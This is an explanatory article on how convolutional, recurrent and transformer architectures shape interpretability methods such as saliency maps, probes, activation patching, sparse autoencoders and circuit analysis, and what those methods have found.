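# How neural network architecture shapes interpretability methods and what they find

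## What an explanation method takes from the architecture

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random, and training gradually changes them until the network's outputs fit a body of data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs.

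People design a network's architecture, which consists of its steps and the connections between them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treats the architecture as an ansatz, a form that a physicist assumes in advance and then fits to data by adjusting its free parameters. Explanation methods have to work with that form. A heat map over a photograph relies on layers that preserve the photograph's layout. A classifier that reads a network's memory requires that memory to be stored in one place, and a method that credits each layer with a share of the output works best where the layers' contributions add up. Each change of architecture removed some of these conditions and created others.

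### How information moves between positions

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent the token at position t as a vector $x_t$. The numbers and vectors the network then computes from an input are called activations. Most architectures pass activations between positions by convolution, recurrence or attention.

A convolution with a window of three positions computes

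$$y_t = W_{-1}x_{t-1} + W_0x_t + W_1x_{t+1}.$$

Each output of a convolutional layer is a weighted sum of one input and its close neighbours, with the same weights at every position. In an image, the neighbours lie in two dimensions, and the outputs of one set of weights (a filter) form a grid that keeps the layout of the image.

A recurrent network takes its input in order and updates a state vector $h_t$:

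$$h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t).$$

Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current input, so a fixed-size vector has to carry everything the network retains from earlier inputs.

A softmax attention layer, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues defined it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), derives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the vector at each position and computes

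$$y_t = \sum_s a_{ts}v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_u \exp(q_t\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

Each output is a weighted average of the values at all positions, with more weight on positions whose keys better match the query. Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the query-key products from growing so large that the gradients nearly vanish during training. The attention weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one. They change with every input, unlike the weights of a convolution, which stay fixed after training.

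In the sentence "Dogs near the house bark", the last word has to agree with the first. In this example, the input is 1 at "Dogs", to mark a plural subject, and 0 elsewhere. The convolution is assumed to add its three inputs with weights of 1, and the recurrent update to halve the old state and add the new input (leaving out the tanh). For attention, the query at "bark" is assumed to match the key at "Dogs" with a scaled score of 2.77 and every other key with a score of 0.

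| | Dogs | near | the | house | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one convolution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two convolutions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Attention weights for the output at "bark" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Convolution moves the plural mark one place per layer, so the mark reaches "bark" only in the fourth layer. An output midway between the two words can cover both sooner. D2L's *Self-Attention and Positional Encoding*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which two layers with this window are enough for one output to cover both the first and the fifth token. Recurrence carries the mark to "bark" in four updates, at a sixteenth of its strength and in the same vector as whatever the words in between contributed. Attention carries it there in one step, at a strength of 0.80.

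Attention connects positions directly by comparing every position with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length. D2L calls it "prohibitively slow for very long sequences". Attention also averages information from different positions, which can blur the differences between them. To counter this, Vaswani and colleagues ran several attention computations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer, with eight per layer in their base model.

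The transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. At any depth, apart from some rescaling, this vector equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An analyst can therefore examine both this sum and a table of attention weights in a transformer, whereas a convolutional network provides feature maps and a recurrent network provides a hidden state.

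### Attribution, probing and intervention

The goals of interpretability research have changed over time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes early work on models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. With larger networks, researchers began asking why a model made a particular decision, and with more recent ones, how a model solves a whole class of problems.

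Attribution was developed to explain single decisions. It assigns each input, or each internal part, a score for its contribution to an output. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the output $f$ would change if input $i$ changed slightly. This requires the network to be differentiable from end to end. To form a readable picture, the scores must also belong to units with a position, such as pixels, tokens, or the cells of a convolutional map. Attention weights look like attribution scores that the architecture already provides, so many people have used them that way. Barez and colleagues see attribution as useful for debugging and a first audit. It identifies the inputs that matter but doesn't show what the network does with them, and different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction.

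A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, often by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector, $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, and $p$ might be the probability that the subject of the sentence is plural. Probing needs labelled examples and a vector from a known place in the network. In a recurrent network, the obvious choice is the state, which holds whatever the network has kept of the past. A transformer has one vector per token per layer, and the analyst has to choose among them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may never use it.

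To find out whether it does, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and activation patching copies in an activation from a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing the activations of parts $S$ on input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement and $M$ a measure of the output. Suppose that a model has to continue "The dogs near the house", and let $M$ be its score for "bark" minus its score for "barks". An analyst runs the model on "The dog near the house", saves one activation, inserts it at the same place in the run with "dogs", and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If $M$ falls sharply, that activation carried the number of the subject, or at least something that affects it.

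Patching requires a network with separable parts and two runs that line up position by position. A transformer has many such parts, because each head at each token adds its own term to the residual stream. In a single-layer recurrent network, replacing the whole state at one step replaces everything the network has retained so far, so a finer test has to patch individual entries of the state. In a sparse expert model, a patch can change which experts later layers select, and the measured effect then reflects both the patched value and the change of experts.

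Path patching tests a single connection between two parts of a network. Testing every connection takes a separate run for each, so researchers often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Superposition and feature dictionaries

None of these methods determines what counts as a part of the network. The neuron, a single entry in a layer's activation vector, is the obvious choice but often a poor one, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic and conclude that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components".

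The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are a third of a turn apart. Both neurons respond to more than one feature, so neither has a single meaning, but the features can still be recovered if only one is active at a time. When the second feature is active, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. When two features are active together, the same procedure returns each at half strength. Superposition therefore causes more error the more often features are active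 together.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition. Architecture also influences which directions represent features. Inside a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no comparable operation, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

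A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions. It is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ has more entries than $h$, often several times as many, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

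$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum also shrinks the entries for features that are clearly present, so some variants drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. In the example with two neurons, a dictionary with the three directions as columns would correctly identify any single active feature.

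An SAE needs a large sample of activations from one site, and those activations must be roughly sums of directions. Its advantage over a probe is that it needs no labels, although someone still has to inspect the inputs that activate a feature to name it. The dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues warn that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

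SAEs describe a vector and leave out the step that produced it. A transcoder covers the step. It is a sparse stand-in for a feed-forward layer, with the same form as an SAE but a different target: it takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output,

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}).$$

Researchers can then follow a prediction from feature to feature through the feed-forward layers. The usual procedure copies the attention weights from the original run and holds them fixed, so it does not explain why the weights had those values.

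### Faithful explanations and artefacts

A faithful explanation matches what the network computed, but an explanation can easily seem plausible to people without being faithful. If a heat map for the answer "dog" covers the dog, most viewers will accept it, even if the network relied on the lawn. Dictionary features raise the same problem. Barez and colleagues stress that a feature with one clear meaning may play no causal part in what the network does next. Intervention is the main check, but it seldom settles whether an explanation is faithful, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour and several explanations can fit every observation. Barez and colleagues cite research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, in which a second team found the first published explanation incomplete and a third team found both teams' explanations incomplete.

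The word "artefact" has two senses here. It can mean an object that researchers identify inside a trained network and study, such as a feature, an attention head or a circuit (a small set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation). It can also mean a by-product, a pattern that comes from a design choice or the measuring method and is unrelated to the content. For example, softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and a large weight on a comma may have nothing to do with the comma. Measuring tools also create by-products. An SAE or a transcoder can reproduce a network's activations through a different computation, so it may contain features that the network lacks.

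### Which architectures dominated when

Elman's simple recurrent network dates from 1990. Convolutional networks took over image recognition after AlexNet's success in 2012, while recurrent networks became the standard for text. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues still described the dominant models for tasks such as translation as recurrent or convolutional, with attention as an addition. Their transformer kept attention but removed recurrence and convolution. BERT, a transformer language model published in 2019, drew many interpretability researchers to the new architecture, which has dominated language modelling since.

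Few transformers from 2025 and 2026 have the plain architecture. *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) lists 102 language models as of September 2026, and many of their names include both the total number of parameters and the number active on each token. Models with these two sizes are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is one example (Constantin, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, 2026).

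Recurrence has also returned. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a hybrid that combines experts and attention with layers of Mamba, a modern recurrent design. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger hybrid with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Convolution has returned on a small scale. Marin 535B-A23B, which finished its main training in November 2026, sends each token to 8 of 384 experts. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model applies convolutions four tokens wide to the attention keys and to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and that three in four of its attention layers cover only a window of 2,048 tokens.

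## Convolutional networks: heat maps, visualised features and image circuits

Convolutional layers suit visual explanation because they preserve the spatial layout of the image and apply the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel. A high value near the top left of a channel comes from something near the top left of the photograph, and a channel that responds to fur in one corner responds to fur in every corner. Researchers can therefore use heat maps to study where a channel is active in one photograph, and synthetic images or large photograph collections to study what it responds to in general.

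The spatial layout grows coarser with depth. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and much of the work on image features has used it. In its last convolutional layers, a 7 by 7 grid of cells represents a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value also depends on a wide area around that block.

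### Heat maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced gradient saliency for these networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). If $S$ is the score for a class before the softmax, and $x_{ijc}$ is the value of colour $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$, the saliency of the pixel is

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|.$$

One backward pass gives the whole map. The map measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. For example, if more fur raises the score for "dog" only up to a limit, and the photograph is past that limit, the gradient is zero even though the fur produced the score. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

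Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), traced a single activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, applying the same filters transposed. Where a pooling layer had kept only the largest value in a block, they returned that value to its original position. In AlexNet, as Barez and colleagues recount, early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The pictures also showed distortions in the second layer, caused by the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. Smaller filters with a step of two pixels improved accuracy.

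These methods differ in how they pass a signal backward through a ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes the signal wherever the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's method passes it wherever the backward signal itself is positive, regardless of the input. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, requires both to be positive and produces much sharper pictures.

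Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues (2017), moves the heat map from the pixels to a late convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $Z$ the number of cells. Each channel receives a weight equal to its average gradient, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

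Suppose a layer has four cells and two channels, one for fur and one for grass, and $S$ is the score for "dog". The average gradients in the table below are 0.2 for fur and −0.1 for grass.

| Cell | Fur activation | Fur gradient | Grass activation | Grass gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
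| Bottom left | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The top right cell is highlighted, although a small change in its fur activation would leave the score for "dog" unchanged. Averaging the gradients causes this error, so Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell instead. The error can't arise in the last layer of InceptionV1, because the network averages each channel over the grid and passes the averages to a single linear layer. Every cell of a channel therefore has the same gradient. Whether a Grad-CAM map is faithful thus depends partly on the layers after the one it is computed from.

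### Randomisation tests

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the new maps with the originals. In another test, they compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained until it had memorised shuffled labels.

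Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same as the upper layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. With integrated gradients, the ranking of the pixels changed, but the maps still looked much like the originals because the method multiplies by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produces pictures that resemble some saliency maps.

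Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) traced the failure of guided backpropagation to the architecture. They showed mathematically that its rule for ReLUs, combined with the local connections of convolutional layers, partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the class, which is why its pictures are so sharp.

Other replies criticised the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of tasks had influenced the results, and some of the conclusions changed when they used simple tasks of their own. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that uninformative, noisy maps easily score well. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep strongly influencing the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, but failing by a wide margin is more informative.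 A map that hardly depends on the upper layers can't explain how those layers chose between two classes.

### Synthetic images and labelled concepts

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen channel. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats:

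$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

The term $R$ penalises unnatural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that without this penalty, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the channel strongly but do not occur in photographs.

Part of this noise comes from layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2 and 4 only once. The backward pass adds the gradients from every position of the filter, so some pixels receive twice as many terms as their neighbours. In two dimensions the ratio rises to four, and the gradient shows a checkerboard unrelated to the photograph. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard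 Artifacts*, found the same pattern in images from generative networks, including untrained ones. Shifting the image by a few random pixels at each step cancels much of the pattern.

Researchers have several other ways to suppress the noise. Blurring removes fine patterns but also weakens real edges. Using a second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which details came from the network under study.

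A single synthetic image can also mislead. The image generated for one channel in InceptionV1 resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to the networks' behaviour on natural photographs.

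Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the viewer's judgement with labelled images. It uses a collection in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, it marks the places where the activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the outlines for each concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

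A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the shared area is more than 4% of the combined area, which is a lenient threshold. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested random combinations of channels and found that they matched concepts less often than single channels did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar impression from visualisations, although they noted earlier work in which random directions seemed just as meaningful. The ReLU may explain why concepts tend to align with single channels, as it may for single neurons in feed-forward layers.

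### Reading circuits from the weights

Labelling a channel by what it responds to does not explain how the network computes that response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for the explanation in the weights of InceptionV1. A convolution connects any two channels in neighbouring layers through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Once researchers know what both channels respond to, they can read the grid as a picture of how the earlier channel affects the later one.

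Their main example is a family of curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each detector, which they call a neuron, responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation. The layer before it has simpler curve detectors. The 5 by 5 grid of weights connecting a simple detector to a later one with the same orientation is positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it, so the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. The weights from simple detectors with the opposite orientation are negative in the same places. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the detector, so an explanation of one neuron carries over to the rest of the family.

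This reading simplifies the network. InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels with a 1 by 1 convolution, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of convolution weights together and ignored the ReLU. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

The same approach worked for a feature that nobody had predicted. Some neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes how the weights into one of these neurons make most inputs either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse.

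In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the ten curve neurons in mixed3b behave as expected from their weights. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. Strong activations corresponded to curves in the expected orientation. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's activation gradually faded as the next neuron became active. Drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.

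Clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average activation. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and attribution pictures did show faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But those pictures come from the neuron's own curve-shaped weights, so they may tend to show curves in any image. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neurons' activation by several standard deviations.

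In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set a network's weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm that the trained network uses to detect curves. The resulting curve neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This was the strongest evidence for their account, because a seriously mistaken one would probably have produced different responses.

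Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, as well as in InceptionV1. This suggests that the feature comes from natural images and does not depend on InceptionV1's design, although they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

Later layers were harder to interpret because they contain polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between features. Olah and colleagues also saw superposition in the weights. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

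Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that their ten curve-detecting neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps. These detectors are stored as combinations of neurons, so a catalogue of single neurons would have missed them. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

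### Weight banding and branch specialisation

Some patterns in the weights depend on the design of the whole network. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. They suspected that the stripes result from global average pooling, which averages each channel over the grid and so discards all information about position. Striped weights distinguish top from bottom but not left from right, so they could encode vertical position before pooling removes it.

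To test this, the team trained several versions of a simplified network. Rotating every training image by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. Removing the pooling step eliminated them, but the final layer then had 49 times as many parameters. Averaging only along each row moved the stripes to the preceding layer, which surprised the team. Both main results held in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 kept its stripes without the pooling. The stripes therefore have two causes, the pooling step and the importance of height in photographs, but the VGG19 result shows that this explanation is incomplete.

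Architecture also affects which part of a network learns a feature. AlexNet's designers split its first layers into two branches to fit them on two graphics processors, and one branch learned black-and-white patterns while the other learned colours. Most layers of InceptionV1 have four parallel branches with filters of different sizes. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that all 30 curve-related features in one of these layers, mixed3b, were in the 5 by 5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The chance of this happening at random is below 1 in $10^{20}$.

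Filter size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the previous layer's 5 by 5 branch specialises in colour and contains no curves. Voss and colleagues suggest that branches reveal a grouping that would exist without them. In a version of InceptionV1 without branches in its first two convolutional layers, the main difference in how neurons connected was still between colour and black-and-white neurons.

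Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this work to five later layers, training each autoencoder on about a billion activation vectors with 32 active features at a time. In four of the five layers, the 5 by 5 branch held mostly animal features, such as animals facing left or right, body parts, and the fur of particular dogs. The evidence is weaker than for the early layers because it consists of selected examples. One animal feature in mixed4c had around 40% of its norm on neurons of the 5 by 5 branch. If that figure compares vector lengths, it is only slightly above the 35% or so that a feature spread evenly over the layer's 512 channels would have on the branch's 64.

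### Tests with human subjects

Most of these findings rest on researchers' own judgement of selected neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well other people could understand randomly chosen neurons. Researchers had some reason to expect networks developed since GoogLeNet to be easier to understand. Larger networks have more room for each feature and might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data make more human-like decisions.

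The team compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. The others included residual networks, a vision transformer, and two models trained on 400 million images. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The full data set has more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

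Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model when natural photographs served as examples. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and both ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images from feature visualisation helped less than photographs in every model tested. They helped more with a residual network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, but photographs were still far more useful.

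The 80% figure overstates how interpretable all nine models are, because the new photographs produced some of the most extreme activations in the data set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two residual networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. People could recognise what activates a unit most, but they understood its ordinary behaviour poorly.

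Network Dissection had been more favourable to newer designs, finding more concept detectors in ResNet and VGG than in GoogLeNet. The two results are compatible, since a network can contain detectors for more concepts while its average unit is just as hard to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, so their result does not show whether combinations of units, such as those that sparse autoencoders find, are clearer in larger models.

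### Patch tokens

Vision transformers cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each patch as a token. At that size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patch tokens. Many models also add a class token and compute their prediction from it. Attention can mix information from the whole image in the first layer, so a token's position is a less reliable guide to its content than the position of a cell in a convolutional feature map. Some background tokens store information about the whole image, which is one reason designers later added register tokens.

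Grad-CAM still works if the analyst arranges the tokens back into a grid and chooses the layer carefully. When the answer depends only on the class token, the patch vectors after the last attention layer don't affect the score, so their gradients and the resulting map are zero. The analyst has to use activations from before that layer. Attention rollout produces a heat map without this step by combining attention weights across layers.

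Feature visualisation transferred less well, producing no coherent images when applied unchanged to a vision transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures by adapting it to the feed-forward layers, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that this depended on adding large amounts of noise, which amounts to a random search for activating images. Because the pictures became unintelligible with less noise, Zimmermann and colleagues left vision transformers out of the synthetic half of their experiment.

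Sparse autoencoders carried over more easily, because each patch token has an activation vector, just as each cell in a convolutional layer does. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel and colleagues extracted a dictionary of 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For classification, the model uses features that are active everywhere except on the object being classified. A heat map of such a feature would cover the background, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model had ignored the object.

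## Recurrent networks: hidden states, single cells and probes

A recurrent network updates the same hidden-state entries at each word, so the entries do not correspond to positions in the sentence and provide no grid for a heat map. Researchers therefore study how the hidden state changes from one word to the next.

### State trajectories

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained his simple recurrent network to predict the next word. He then trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences from a small artificial grammar in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). Each word had an arbitrary code, so "boy" was no more similar to "boys" than to "chases". In a sentence such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network had to retain the subject's number through the relative clause.

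Elman recorded the hidden state after every word and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the states varied most. The second component showed whether the main subject was singular or plural. He tested this with "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. The states for the two sentences stayed apart along this direction throughout the relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered.

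Other components showed the depth of embedding. A relative clause followed almost the same path as a main clause, but shifted slightly, and a clause nested inside the relative clause was shifted further. The pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

These plots show what the state contains, but the components are ranked by variance, not by their effect on the output. The network also distinguished successive relative clauses even where the prediction task did not require it. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found something similar in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, using a network trained on strings from a simple grammar. Its states formed clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar, but each cluster was further divided by the path that led to the node.

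### Extracting finite-state automata

The clusters suggested that a recurrent network might be explained more completely as a finite-state automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol. If the network has learned such a rule, it should be possible to write the rule down.

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided the range of each hidden neuron into $q$ equal parts, which splits the state space of $N$ neurons into $q^N$ regions. Starting from the initial state, they fed in each possible symbol, noted which region the network moved to, and repeated this from every new region. They then merged redundant states with a standard algorithm.

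Suppose a network with two neurons has to accept strings with an even number of 1s. Its hidden state starts at $(0.1, 0.9)$, moves to $(0.8, 0.2)$ after one 1, and to $(0.2, 0.8)$ after a second 1. With $q=2$, the first and last states fall in the same region, so the extracted automaton has two states, and each 1 switches between them.

Giles and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated grammar that they had not inspected, and recovered its ten-state automaton exactly. The trained networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the automaton classified them all correctly. The automaton therefore described the grammar better than it described the networks, because it did not reproduce their errors.

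The number of regions grows too fast for larger networks, reaching $2^{50}$ with only 50 neurons and $q=2$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided this by starting with a single region and splitting it only when necessary. Their method uses the L* learning algorithm to build a candidate automaton from the network's classifications of chosen strings, then compares the candidate with a coarse division of the network's state space. Where the two conflict, it runs the network on the string in question and either corrects the automaton or refines the division.

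This method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network classified email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net" as an address. Weiss and colleagues could not extract a good automaton from it within 400 seconds. The method works well when a network's behaviour is simple enough for a small automaton to describe, which is unlikely for a language model trained on ordinary text. It does not require recurrence, and *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies it to transformers.

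### Readable cells

Simple recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a separate memory vector $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network uses the current input and the previous hidden state to compute the new content $g_t$ and three gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in $h_t$. Each entry of the memory $c_t$ is called a cell.

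Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by the activation of one cell at a time. One cell tracked the length of the line, starting high on each new line and falling with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and the activation of another rose with the code's indentation. Training passed gradients back over at most 100 characters, but the quotation cell stayed on for about 230.

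Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable role. Inspection by eye can find only cells whose behaviour a person can name, and colouring text by a cell's activation does not show whether the network's predictions depend on that cell. The team had separate evidence that the network kept track of open braces. The network predicted closing braces better than a model that used only the last 20 characters, and its advantage grew until the opening and closing braces were about 60 characters apart, then slowly declined.

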